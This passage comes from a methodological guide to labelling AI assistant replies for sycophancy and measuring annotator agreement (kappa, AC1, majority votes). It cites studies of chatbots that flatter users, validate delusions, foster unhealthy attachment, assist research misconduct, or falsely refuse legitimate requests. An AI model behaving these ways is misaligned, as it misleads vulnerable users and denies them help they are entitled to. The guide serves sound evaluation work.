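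All three annotators read the reply correctly and followed their instructions. If 12 of the team's 100 conversations were like this one, measured alignment would be 12 points higher using the scale than using pass or fail, even though the assistant was the same.

**Pass or fail** labels don't record severity, so the café reply gets the same label as one that praises the budget and never mentions rent. Annotators also have to weigh every consideration at once, and they can set different thresholds for passing. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine developers grade model outputs with a thumbs up or down, and three of them struggled to keep all their criteria in mind. Model judges' thresholds differ too. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it passes a wrong answer. Switching to a detailed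 prompt lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points and switching models changed it by up to 56.1, though accuracy barely changed. Of two equally accurate judges, one can therefore overstate the failure rate while the other understates it.

**Graded scales** record severity, but annotators may mean different things by the same number. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators used a 1–5 scale to rate a model's summaries of legal issues in 20 court judgments. They gave the same score for how generally the model had stated the issue 64% of the time, and came within one point of each other 93% of the time. A one-point difference matters little in an average, but it changes whether an item passes if the team's cut-off falls between the two scores.

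The range of the scale also affects ratings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate the toxicity of sentences on four scales, then converted the results to the 1–7 scale that human raters had used. Judges using −3 to 3 rated toxicity too high by 0.31 points on average, probably because they read zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. The finest scales, 0–1 with decimals and 0–100, gave slightly smaller errors than the coarser ones. However, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the closest agreement between people and models on a 0–5 scale. No scale is clearly best, so it is safest for a team to give annotators and judges the same scale, describe each point in words, and keep the scale unchanged between measurements.

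**Checklists** show which faults a reply has, but not how much each one matters unless somebody assigns weights. They also miss any fault that nobody listed. Annotators have most trouble with criteria that a reply partly meets. The café reply discloses the serious problem, but only after two paragraphs of encouragement, and a yes-or-no box can't record that delay. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found model judges stricter than human experts about whether an output satisfied a checklist item, and suggests that they treated partial fulfilment differently. A similar problem appeared in *Autorubric* (2026), where 50 items were labelled a second time without sight of the first labels. Disagreements about factual accuracy typically arose when an omission was counted as an error in only one of the two passes.

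**An explicit "cannot tell" option** stops annotators from guessing when the transcript lacks the evidence. If the café budget were in an attachment that the annotators couldn't open, they couldn't know whether the numbers were solid. Anthropic similarly advises letting model judges return "Unknown". The option does create missing data, and annotators may use it to avoid difficult decisions. Suppose they mark 84 conversations acceptable, 8 sycophantic and 8 "cannot tell". Dropping the last group gives a measured alignment of 91%, but the true share for these 100 conversations could be from 84% to 92%. The team should report that range, because the unclear conversations may well contain more sycophancy than the clear ones.

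The label should also make clear whose uncertainty it records. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, describe a scheme at the UK's AI Security Institute with four grades: correct, partially correct, incorrect and no answer. "No answer" means that the tested model declined to respond, not that the grader was unsure. Even short category names can mislead. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, annotators sometimes took "no regression" to mean that performance had not got worse. The researchers had meant that the original answer was already right, so they renamed the category "already correct".

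### Checklists against a single overall score

Researchers disagree about whether breaking a judgement into parts improves it. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) reports Google research that supports doing so. The team replaced graded scales for rating answers about diabetes, heart disease and obesity with a longer list of narrow yes-or-no questions. Raters then agreed more closely with one another, and automatic ratings tracked human ones better. Removing the questions irrelevant to each answer cut the rating time by more than half, making it faster than using the graded scales.

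The Google team also tested whether each method could detect a known drop in quality. A model answered health questions for 141 people with metabolic conditions, once with their full data and once without key measurements. Automatic scoring with yes-or-no questions consistently rated the answers given without those measurements lower. With graded scales, the difference was smaller and inconsistent.

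Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a policy research organisation, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*. They compared model judges that applied a whole rubric at once with judges that scored each criterion separately and combined the results. They measured error as the average distance from human scores, as a percentage of the scale. On HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error was 9.8% with the whole rubric and 23.5% with separate criteria. On school essays, GPT-4o's error was 11.9% with the whole rubric and 15.5% with separate criteria, while GPT-4.1 did about equally well either way.

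These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams measured different things. Google measured consistency between raters and sensitivity to missing health data. Its narrow questions could cover that data directly, so they were well suited to detecting its absence. RAND measured distance from a human score. For the essays, that score was a single overall grade, which a judge using the same whole rubric could imitate directly, while a judge with separate criteria had to combine several scores to reach it. Those criteria came from a language model, and their weights were tuned on artificial examples, so RAND's result may partly reflect poor checklists.

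RAND's closest equivalent to Google's method was a list of required items, each judged separately as yes or no. On 48 biology answers, which experts had also graded against lists, the list reduced the error for the three cheaper models (Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 26.3% to 15.5%) but slightly raised it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. On 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA, which experts had graded on a 0–6 scale of success, the list raised the error for all five models. RAND left out models that reason at length before answering, so its preference for one rubric may not apply to current judges.

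Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gives more direct evidence that the best method depends on what the label measures. LLM judges decided whether a reference text fully supported an answer, partly supported it or did not support it. Some checked each claim in the answer separately, while others applied a rubric to the whole answer. On a dataset where incomplete answers counted as only partly supported, the whole-answer method was 7 to 16 points more accurate, because checking an answer's claims doesn't reveal what the answer omits. Checking whether the answer contained each claim in the reference text was more accurate still, by another 12 to 21 points. On a dataset of common misconceptions, where the task was to spot contradictions, checking the answer's claims worked at least as well as the rubric.

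For the sycophancy team, this suggests deciding what counts as a failure before deciding whether to check replies claim by claim. That method suits the task if any false reassurance is a failure. If the team is worried that the assistant omits problems, annotators need a list of the problems a frank reply would raise.

An overall verdict may not follow from the criterion scores given alongside it. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four models compare pairs of answers to 500 difficult user queries. The models scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. A regression on the five scores left unexplained 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and about 90% in those of DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, so the models hardly distinguished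 between them.

Some of the unexplained variation may be ordinary noise, and the study covers only one benchmark and four judges that are fairly weak by current standards. But it shows that putting a detailed rubric in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the judge bases its verdict on it. Human raters have a related weakness, the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the score on every criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore had its judges assess one criterion at a time in its main runs. When Feuer and colleagues tried that, the scores changed a great deal but the ranking of the tested models stayed the same.

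### Criteria drift

Annotators often work out their criteria only by labelling, which Shankar and colleagues called criteria drift. In their study, nine developers used a tool called EvalGen to build automatic checks for a model that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. As they graded the outputs, some developers wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two developers began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most of the entities were proper nouns. Another said "I think it's hard to know until you see it" when unsure how to treat hashtags.

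Several developers went back and changed their earlier grades. Another twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, in order to stay consistent with previous grades. This kept the labels uniform, but they followed a rule the developer no longer believed in.

Drift can distort a small set considerably. Suppose the sycophancy annotators mark 4 of the first 60 conversations as sycophantic. They then reach the café transcript and decide that false reassurance counts even if the assistant corrects it later. Under this stricter rule, they mark 6 of the remaining 40. The overall rate is 10%, but it combines 7% under the first rule with 15% under the second. If relabelling the first 60 turns up five more cases, the overall rate under the stricter rule is 15%. If the annotators had labelled all the old prompt's replies before the new prompt's, the change of rule would have made the new prompt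 look worse.

Early labels therefore need redoing whenever a change to the rule could affect them. A trial round on conversations outside the set reduces this relabelling. One developer in the study thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen typically collect answers and revise the questions and grading guidance two or three times before they finalise a test. They treat difficulty in grading as a sign that the guidance needs work.

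Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because people adapt them to the outputs they see and a new model can fail in new ways. Their evidence comes from nine people in short sessions on one task, which isn't enough to establish this. Even if they are right, a team can keep its rules constant during one comparison. If it later changes the rules, it has to relabel the old outputs before comparing old and new scores.

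### Whose opinion the labels record

How much freedom annotators should have depends on the question the evaluation set is meant to answer. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, which records annotators' own views, from prescriptive labelling, which asks them to apply one written rule even if they disagree with it. Descriptive labelling suits a team that wants to know whether users feel flattered, while prescriptive labelling suits a team checking whether its assistant follows company policy.

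In one study, three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally found each post hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a one-sentence definition. Pairs of annotators agreed 74% of the time in the first group, 94% in the second and 73% in the third (kappa was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15). Many golden sets have only a one-sentence definition, which in this study produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions.

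The high agreement in the second group shows that people can apply a detailed rule consistently, but the rule may still be a bad one. In a descriptive set, the team may want to study disagreement, which a majority vote would erase. Röttger and colleagues warn mainly about datasets whose guidelines are too vague to enforce a rule and whose annotators are too few to survey opinion.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) develops the prescriptive approach by having annotators record which guideline they based each label on. This would make criteria drift easier to correct, since a team that changed a guideline could find the labels that relied on it.

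### Blind labelling and authors as annotators

An annotator who knows which replies came from the new system prompt may judge them more leniently. In the earlier comparison, the new prompt fixed 8 replies and spoiled 4, for a p-value of 0.39. If the annotator had passed three of the four spoiled replies, the split would have been 8 to 1 and the p-value 0.04, so three lenient decisions in 100 would have made the result statistically significant.

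Blind labelling prevents this by hiding where each reply came from. The team removes the prompt's name, shuffles old and new replies together and hides any judge's verdict. Both annotators for *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* did not know which experimental condition they were labelling. Blinding is imperfect when the conditions produce recognisable styles, and the person who wrote the new prompt is the hardest to blind because they know what its replies sound like.

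Authors often label their own system's outputs because they understand the task best and cost nothing extra. But they have a stake in the result and may apply rules they never wrote down. Zhang labelled 60 of the study's items by hand and disagreed with the automatically constructed labels on nine, all incomplete answers that Zhang considered fully supported. Those nine label changes reversed the ranking of the methods. For all three judge models tested on these items, checking the answer's claims now beat the whole-answer rubric by one or two items.

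Zhang did not verify that this labelling was blind to the judges' outputs, and no second annotator checked it. The paper therefore presents the reversal as evidence that rankings depend on the labelling standard, not as an estimate of what people in general would prefer. An outside annotator working only from the written guidelines could have shown whether another reader would assign the same labels.

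## What do agreement statistics show about the labels?

An outside annotator gives a team a second set of labels to compare with the first. Suppose two annotators label the team's 100 conversations without seeing each other's work. Each marks 10 as sycophantic, but they agree on only 6 of these:

| | B marks it sycophantic | B marks it acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks it sycophantic | 6 | 4 | 10 |
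| A marks it acceptable | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of items with matching labels, here (6 + 86)/100 = 92%. Annotators could score high on this measure without reading the conversations. If A and B each marked a tenth of them at random, both would mark a given conversation with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so they would agree on about 82% of conversations.

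Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the sum, over all labels, of the share of items to which A gave the label multiplied by the share to which B gave it. Here kappa is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.56, so the annotators' agreement was 10 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 18. If they had agreed on one more sycophantic conversation while still marking ten each, percent agreement would have risen by 2 points and kappa by 0.11.

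### More annotators, ordered scales and missing labels

Cohen's kappa is for two annotators and labels with no natural order. When three or more people label each item, a team needs Fleiss' kappa. Its observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs that agree on an item, averaged over items, and its expected agreement uses the label frequencies of all annotators combined. Every item must have the same number of labels, but they needn't come from the same people.

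Weighted kappa is for graded scales. On a 1–5 scale of flattery, ordinary kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty, usually the distance between the two scores or the square of that distance:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty)/(average penalty expected by chance)

If the penalty for a disagreement is the squared distance between the two ratings, a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 3 against a 4. The choice of penalty can change the result substantially, so a team should state which it used.

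Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form, 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle any number of annotators, most types of scale and missing labels, so it suits sets in which items have different numbers of labels. Items with only one label don't contribute to it. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, only 30 of the 152 items could have contributed.

Fleiss' kappa and alpha are also both 0.56 for the table above. With two annotators, complete labels and similar label frequencies, the choice of statistic makes little difference.

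### Why kappa falls when a behaviour is rare

Suppose the team instead builds an enriched set in which each annotator marks 50 conversations, and they again disagree on eight. Percent agreement is the same but kappa is much higher:

| | Random sample | Enriched set |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark it sycophantic | 6 | 46 |
| Only one does | 8 | 8 |
| Neither does | 86 | 46 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
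| Expected agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Kappa can be close to zero despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. This is the prevalence effect, which some statisticians call the kappa paradox. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* (2026), eight raters applied a hospital checklist to 20 record extracts. On one item, nearly all the answers were the same, so Fleiss' kappa was only 0.027 despite 97% agreement. On five others, everyone gave the same answer every time, so kappa was undefined (zero divided by zero).

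The statistician Kilem Gwet considers this a flaw. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that he blames kappa's formula for expected agreement and proposed AC1, which replaces it. For two labels, AC1 sets expected agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the annotators mark. This value never exceeds 0.5. In the random sample π is 0.1, so expected agreement is 0.18 and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.90. Critics of kappa also object that it models annotators as guessing at random, which careful readers don't do.

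Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that the two statistics measure different things. For a fixed level of agreement, AC1 rises as prevalence moves away from 50%, while kappa falls. If two annotators' labels are unrelated, kappa is 0 but AC1 need not be. In the running example, two annotators who each marked a random tenth of the conversations would get an AC1 of about 0.78. If B never marked anything, the AC1 between A and B would be 0.89, and kappa would be 0.

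It helps to ask what the labels are worth. Imagine two annotators who each label 95% of conversations correctly, whether sycophantic or not, and who make their mistakes independently. Only the prevalence changes between the rows:

| Prevalence | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Share of an annotator's "sycophantic" marks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 95% |
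| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 68% |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 16% |

The annotators are equally skilled in every row, so Gwet's side is right that a low kappa doesn't prove carelessness. But at 1% prevalence, five out of six "sycophantic" marks are wrong, even though AC1 is at its highest. A golden set is meant to provide reference answers about a rare behaviour, so the fall in kappa is a valid warning that those answers may be wrong. AC1 is easier to defend as a measure of how consistently people apply a rule across all items, provided nobody reads it on kappa's scale.

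Agreement on each class is easier to interpret than either statistic. For the sycophantic class, it is twice the number of conversations that both annotators marked as sycophantic, divided by the total number of sycophantic marks, which gives 2 × 6/(10 + 10) = 60%. The same calculation for the acceptable class gives 2 × 86/(90 + 90) = 96%. So when one annotator marks a conversation as sycophantic, the other does too only 60% of the time. In the enriched set, agreement is 92% on both classes. Medical researchers report agreement this way. *Inappropriate Prescriptions in Older People*, which adapted a prescribing checklist into Portuguese, follows published reporting guidelines and gives agreement on positive and negative answers alongside kappa.

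Even these figures don't show whether one annotator marks more conversations than the other. Suppose A had marked 14 conversations and B only 6, all of them among A's 14. Percent agreement would still be 92%, kappa 0.56, AC1 0.90, and agreement on the two classes 60% and 96%. In the original table, each annotator marks four conversations that the other passes, which suggests scattered slips or confusion. In this one, B has a higher threshold, which a clearer rule might fix, and the measured prevalence is 14% or 6% depending on whose labels the team uses. Only the full table distinguishes the two cases, and it has just four numbers, so a team should always publish it along with the agreement on each class.

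### How uncertain kappa is

A rough standard error for kappa is the standard error of percent agreement divided by (1 − expected agreement). For the random sample that gives

√(0.92 × 0.08/100)/0.18 = 0.15

and a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.85. (A fuller formula, which allows for uncertainty in the label frequencies, gives 0.28 to 0.83.) A hundred double-labelled conversations therefore leave it open whether the annotators' agreement is poor or excellent.

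Labelling more conversations doesn't necessarily help:

| Conversations | Each annotator marks | Both mark | Kappa | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6 | 0.56 | 0.26 to 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.32 to 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 0.56 | 0.46 to 0.65 |
| 100 | 50 | 46 | 0.84 | 0.73 to 0.95 |

The annotators in the second row label ten times as many conversations, but the interval is barely narrower because each of them still marks only ten as showing the behaviour. When a behaviour is rare and each annotator marks m items, the standard error of kappa is roughly √((1 − kappa)/2m), which doesn't depend on the total number of items. Halving the width of the first interval would require about 40 marks from each annotator, or some 400 conversations at a prevalence of 10%. Double-labelling a sample enriched for the behaviour would take less work, but the resulting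 kappa would apply to that mix of conversations and not to ordinary traffic.

Fleiss' kappa can measure agreement among more than two annotators, but the usual formula for its variance, which SPSS and other packages implemented, is not valid for confidence intervals. Gwet shows this in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* and offers a replacement.

### "Moderate", "substantial" and "almost perfect"

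Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977:

| Kappa | Landis-Koch label |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Joseph Fleiss instead called values from 0.40 to 0.75 "fair to good" and anything higher "excellent". The running example's 0.56 is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, but its interval runs from "fair" to "almost perfect". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that these categories don't carry over to AC1. A team that switched from kappa to AC1 could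 move from "moderate" to "almost perfect" with the same set of labels.

No single kappa threshold can suit every set. For the equally skilled annotators in the earlier table, kappa would fall from "almost perfect" to "slight" as prevalence fell from 50% to 1%. Kappa also depends on the number of categories. If two annotators are each right 85% of the time, use the labels equally often and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong labels, their kappa is 0.49 with two categories and 0.60 with three. A team that wants to detect a small change in behaviour also needs better labels than one looking for a large change.

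### Agreement in recent evaluations

Published checks of this kind are often small. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or offering themselves as a replacement for human company. Six annotators worked in three pairs, and each pair labelled a different set of 30 responses for whether they broke a particular rule. Over all 90 responses, agreement was 88.9% and kappa was 0.76. Kappa for the individual pairs was 0.63, 0.70 and 0.93, ranging from "substantial" to "almost perfect" agreement. But the best pair disagreed on one response and the worst on five, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.19). Because the pairs labelled different responses, it's also impossible to tell whether the best pair had clearer judgement or easier material.

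In a second round, Huang and colleagues collected 20 responses for each of nine rules. Kappa between annotators ranged from 0.47, for speech that imitates human hesitation or slang, to 0.90 for three other rules. For the two rules closest to sycophancy, kappa was 0.76 (unsolicited flattery) and 0.57 (deferring to users even when they are wrong). People may therefore find it harder to agree about deference than about praise, but the evidence is weak because the rough interval around the 0.57 runs from 0.19 to 0.95.

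Other studies combine several questions into one agreement figure. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026), two people assessed 64 replies to messages written in the voice of someone with psychosis. They answered seven yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it validated a delusion. Their kappa over all 448 answers was 0.80, which the paper calls "substantial" in one place and "almost perfect" in another. These answers provide much less evidence than 448 independent answers would, because there are seven for each reply and the 64 replies respond to only 16 messages.

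The questions probably weren't equally hard. For each question, Reese and colleagues compared their judge models' answers with those the two raters had agreed on. The best judge matched the raters perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but the majority vote of three judges reached a kappa of only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished the user's delusion. These figures measure the judges, so they don't prove that the human raters also struggled with the second question, but a vague question would probably be hard for both.

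Combining questions can also raise kappa artificially, because annotators then get credit just for knowing which question usually gets a "yes". Suppose two annotators answer at random, saying "yes" 90% of the time to one question and 10% of the time to another. They agree on 82% of the answers to each question, and kappa is 0 for each. When the answers are combined, half of them are "yes", so expected agreement drops to 50% and kappa rises to 0.64.

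Something similar affects one of the largest audits. In Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026), in *SciIntBench*, models receive requests for help with research misconduct, in four framings from blatant to well disguised, as well as legitimate requests. Three annotators independently labelled 1,000 sampled responses, 200 for each framing, of which 997 were usable:

| Framing | All three annotators agree | Fleiss' kappa |
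|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 79.5% | 0.62 |
| Overt | 92.5% | 0.90 |
| Covert | 77.2% | 0.66 |
| Most covert | 94.0% | 0.90 |
| Legitimate | 98.0% | 0.84 |
| All responses | 88.3% | 0.88 |

The fifth row shows the prevalence effect. Annotators agreed most often about legitimate requests, yet kappa was lower than for two of the other framings, because models rarely refused such requests and almost every label was the same. The study's two judge models also agreed more often on legitimate requests than on covert ones (99.0% against 92.4%), but with a lower kappa (0.82 against 0.85).

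The overall kappa of 0.88 is higher than the row figures suggest because legitimate requests had their own pair of labels, "helpful compliance" and "false refusal", which annotators could not confuse with the labels for misconduct. The published figures imply an expected agreement of about 36%, which is possible for Fleiss' kappa only with more than two labels. For the four misconduct framings alone, the percentages imply a kappa of at most about 0.81. That is still good agreement, but for covert requests the relevant figure is 0.66.

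*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 medical studies that used judge models. It charts kappas for ten of them, and agreement between judges and experts ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. Because these kappas compare judges with experts, they give little information about the experts' own labels, and errors in those labels limit how well any judge can appear to do. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%.

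The lowest kappa, 0.59, came with 80% raw agreement. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to one category dominating the ratings. But the two figures imply that about 51% agreement was expected by chance, which is about what two evenly used labels would give. If the study had only two categories, the gap is the usual correction for chance. A full table of the ratings would have shown whether one category dominated.

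### Errors that annotators share

All these statistics compare annotators with each other, so they can't detect a mistake that every annotator makes. Suppose five of the 86 conversations that both annotators passed contain flattering but false tax advice, and neither annotator knew enough to recognise it as false. Kappa would still be 0.56. Even if the annotators had agreed on every conversation, giving a kappa of 1, those five labels would still be wrong.

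The table supports an estimate of how many cases both annotators missed, but only under strong assumptions. If every "sycophantic" mark is correct, each annotator caught 6 of the 10 cases that the other found. If they also miss cases independently, each catches about 60% of all cases, so there are about 17 in total. At least one annotator marked 14 of them, which leaves about 3 that both missed. But subtle flattery is hard for everyone to spot, so the annotators probably miss many of the same conversations. The true number would then be higher, though the table doesn't show by how much.

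Raters with similar backgrounds are more likely to make the same errors. The two raters in the psychosis study had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, and Reese and colleagues accept that trained raters might produce more valid labels. The kappa of 0.80 is good evidence that the two raters understood the questions in the same way, but weaker evidence that a psychiatrist would give the same answers. A team can also raise agreement by making its labelling rule worse. If annotators marked a reply as sycophantic only when it contained the words "great idea", they would agree almost perfectly but miss most of the flattery.

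Agreement reached after discussion is not independent evidence either. If A and B discuss their eight disputed conversations and settle each one, their agreement necessarily rises to 100%. The discussion may well improve the labels, since one annotator may point out a sentence the other overlooked. But the agreed labels may also just reflect the opinion of whoever is more senior or more stubborn. Reese and colleagues properly calculated kappa from the raters' separate answers, and only then had them review the disagreements together to produce the final labels.

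Such a review leaves out the 92 conversations on which A and B already agreed, where any shared errors would be. The team can check those too by having someone who took no part in the discussion, preferably with different expertise, label a mix of disputed and undisputed conversations using only the written rules.

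## What if competent annotators disagree?

A and B disagreed on eight of the team's 100 conversations. One of them may have made a mistake, such as skimming past a sentence. The labelling rule may not cover the case, so each annotator decided differently how to handle it. Or both may understand the conversation and the rule but still disagree about whether the reply is acceptable. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), a study of how people perceive classifiers' mistakes, attributes unreliable labels partly to inattention and partly to criteria drift.

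Relabelling can help identify the slips. Two weeks later, A and B label the eight conversations again, mixed with others so that they can't tell which ones they disputed. If one annotator switches to agree with the other on three of them, those three disagreements probably came from slips. An annotator who gives the same label twice more likely holds a settled view.

For three of the remaining five, the annotators' notes show that they read the rule differently. In all three conversations, as in the café reply, the assistant gives false reassurance and later corrects it. The team adds a sentence to the rule saying that such replies count as sycophantic, and two new annotators who have seen only the revised rule agree on all three. The team needs new annotators because A and B know which conversations prompted the change.

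Two disputes remain. In one, a user shares a poem written for their mother's funeral and asks whether it is good, and the assistant calls it beautiful. Annotator A considers this a kind answer on a matter of taste, while annotator B finds the poem clumsy and the praise false. The team shows the exchange to ten people, including editors, bereavement counsellors and ordinary users, and they split six to four. If B had made a mistake, almost no one would have agreed with B. If the counsellors mostly sided with A and the editors with B, the label would depend on whom the team hired, and a panel of ten similar people could not have shown this.

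### How label errors limit a judge's score

Wrong labels make a good judge look worse than it is. Suppose each annotator mislabels a share e of the conversations, and an error by one says nothing about whether the other errs too. With only two possible labels, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreement = 2e(1 − e)

Setting this to 8% gives e = 4.2%. A perfect judge disagrees with A wherever A is wrong, so it scores about 96% against A's labels. A judge that is right on a share a of conversations, with errors unrelated to A's, matches A when both are right or both are wrong:

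judge-human agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A judge that is right 95% of the time therefore scores about 91%. The limit is uncertain in a small set. Eight disagreements in 100 are compatible with a true disagreement rate from 4% to 15%, which corresponds to a limit from 98% down to 92%.

*TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on a Tamil phone call has finished talking, estimates such a limit from a listener's check of 197 clips. The labels were 99.3% accurate where two sources of labels agreed and 93.5% accurate where they didn't, or 97.1% overall. The best model scored 86%, so label errors weren't limiting its score. On three clips, however, seven labellers had all contradicted the listener in the same direction, and replaying the clips showed that the labellers were right.

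A judge can score above the limit by luck. A perfect judge would match at least 99 of A's 100 labels about 8% of the time. If the high score persists on new items, the judge probably shares some of A's errors. If the score drops, the team may have tuned the prompt until the judge reproduced A's mistakes on the original items.

The calculation also assumes that A and B are equally accurate. If B had made all eight mistakes, a perfect judge would score 100% against A and 92% against B. Shared errors do more damage. If c is the share of conversations that both annotators get wrong, and they are equally accurate,

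e = disagreement/2 + c

Counting the five conversations with false tax advice that neither annotator recognised, each annotator is wrong on 9% of conversations, and a perfect judge would agree with either annotator on only 91%. A judge that missed the same five and made no other mistakes would agree on 96%, so a team choosing by agreement would pick the worse judge.

Errors tend to coincide when some conversations are harder than others. Under the earlier assumptions that put the true prevalence at about 17%, A and B each miss 40% of the sycophantic conversations, so their error rate is 6.7% and the limit is 93%. If they are instead equally likely to mislabel sycophantic and non-sycophantic conversations, the same labels imply a prevalence of about 6%. The team can't tell which assumptions are right from two sets of labels alone.

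*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves an upper bound on annotators' average accuracy. The bound holds even if annotators share errors, as long as one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right. It is the square root of the average agreement over all pairs, including each annotator paired with themselves, which counts as 100% agreement. For A and B, the bound is 98%. With many annotators who agree 92% of the time, it approaches 96%. Agreement does not give a lower bound on accuracy.

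### Who decides the label?

Suppose five people label all 100 conversations. All five mark 5 of them as sycophantic, three people mark another 4, two mark another 6, one marks another 5, and nobody marks the other 80. The measured alignment depends on how the team combines these votes:

| Method | Conversations counted as sycophantic | Measured alignment |
|---|---|---|
| One mark is enough | 20 | 80% |
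| Average of all labels | 10.8 | 89.2% |
| Majority vote | 9 | 91% |
| Only unanimous marks count | 5 | 95% |
| One person settles the 15 disputed cases | 5 to 20 | 80% to 95% |

The case for a single rule-setter is that an assistant has to follow one policy, and somebody has to answer for it. The person responsible may know about complaints or legal constraints that a panel doesn't, and will probably apply the rule more consistently than five people would. This fits the prescriptive kind of labelling that Röttger and colleagues describe. The drawback is that the score then measures agreement with one person's judgement, and that person's blind spots become reference answers. Replacing the rule-setter could change the score by several points even if the assistant stayed the same.

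Majority voting works best against independent slips. If three annotators each err independently on 4.2% of conversations, their majority is wrong on only 0.5%, which raises the limit for a perfect judge from 96% to 99.5%. Majority voting doesn't correct errors that most of the panel shares, and it overrules minorities who may have noticed a real problem. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the example of hate speech, where the one annotator who recognises an insult often belongs to an underrepresented group. In the table, majority voting counts 11 conversations as acceptable although at least one annotator objected to each.

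Adjudication, in which someone reviews the disputed cases and the annotators' reasons, can uphold a correct minority. If only one annotator out of five spotted a false claim about tax, a vote would overrule them, but an adjudicator could look up the tax rule. For a behaviour that is easy to overlook, I expect adjudication to lower measured alignment compared with a vote. But an adjudicator can also impose their own taste on cases like the funeral poem.

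Keeping the whole distribution of labels makes most sense where informed people differ, since the team learns more about the poem from a six-to-four split than from either label alone. Measured alignment is then the average, 89.2%, and the team can report the 15 contested conversations separately. The distribution also gives a fairer standard for judges, because even if none of the five people made a mistake, no judge could match a randomly chosen one of them on more than 95% of these conversations. The drawback is the expense of collecting enough labels. With only five, a three-to-two split is compatible with anywhere from 23% to 88% of similar annotators objecting, and the team can't distinguish a mistake from a minority opinion.

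A small team can combine these approaches by relabelling to remove slips, having the rule-setter close gaps in the rule, and recording the split on items where annotators still disagree. It should choose its method before seeing the scores, because if one method gives 80% and another 95%, the team could be swayed by the result it wants.

### When several labels are defensible

One annotator can also find two labels reasonable. B might think the funeral reply is false praise on a strict reading of the rule and harmless on a looser one. Most schemas force B to pick one label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can mislead a team choosing a judge.

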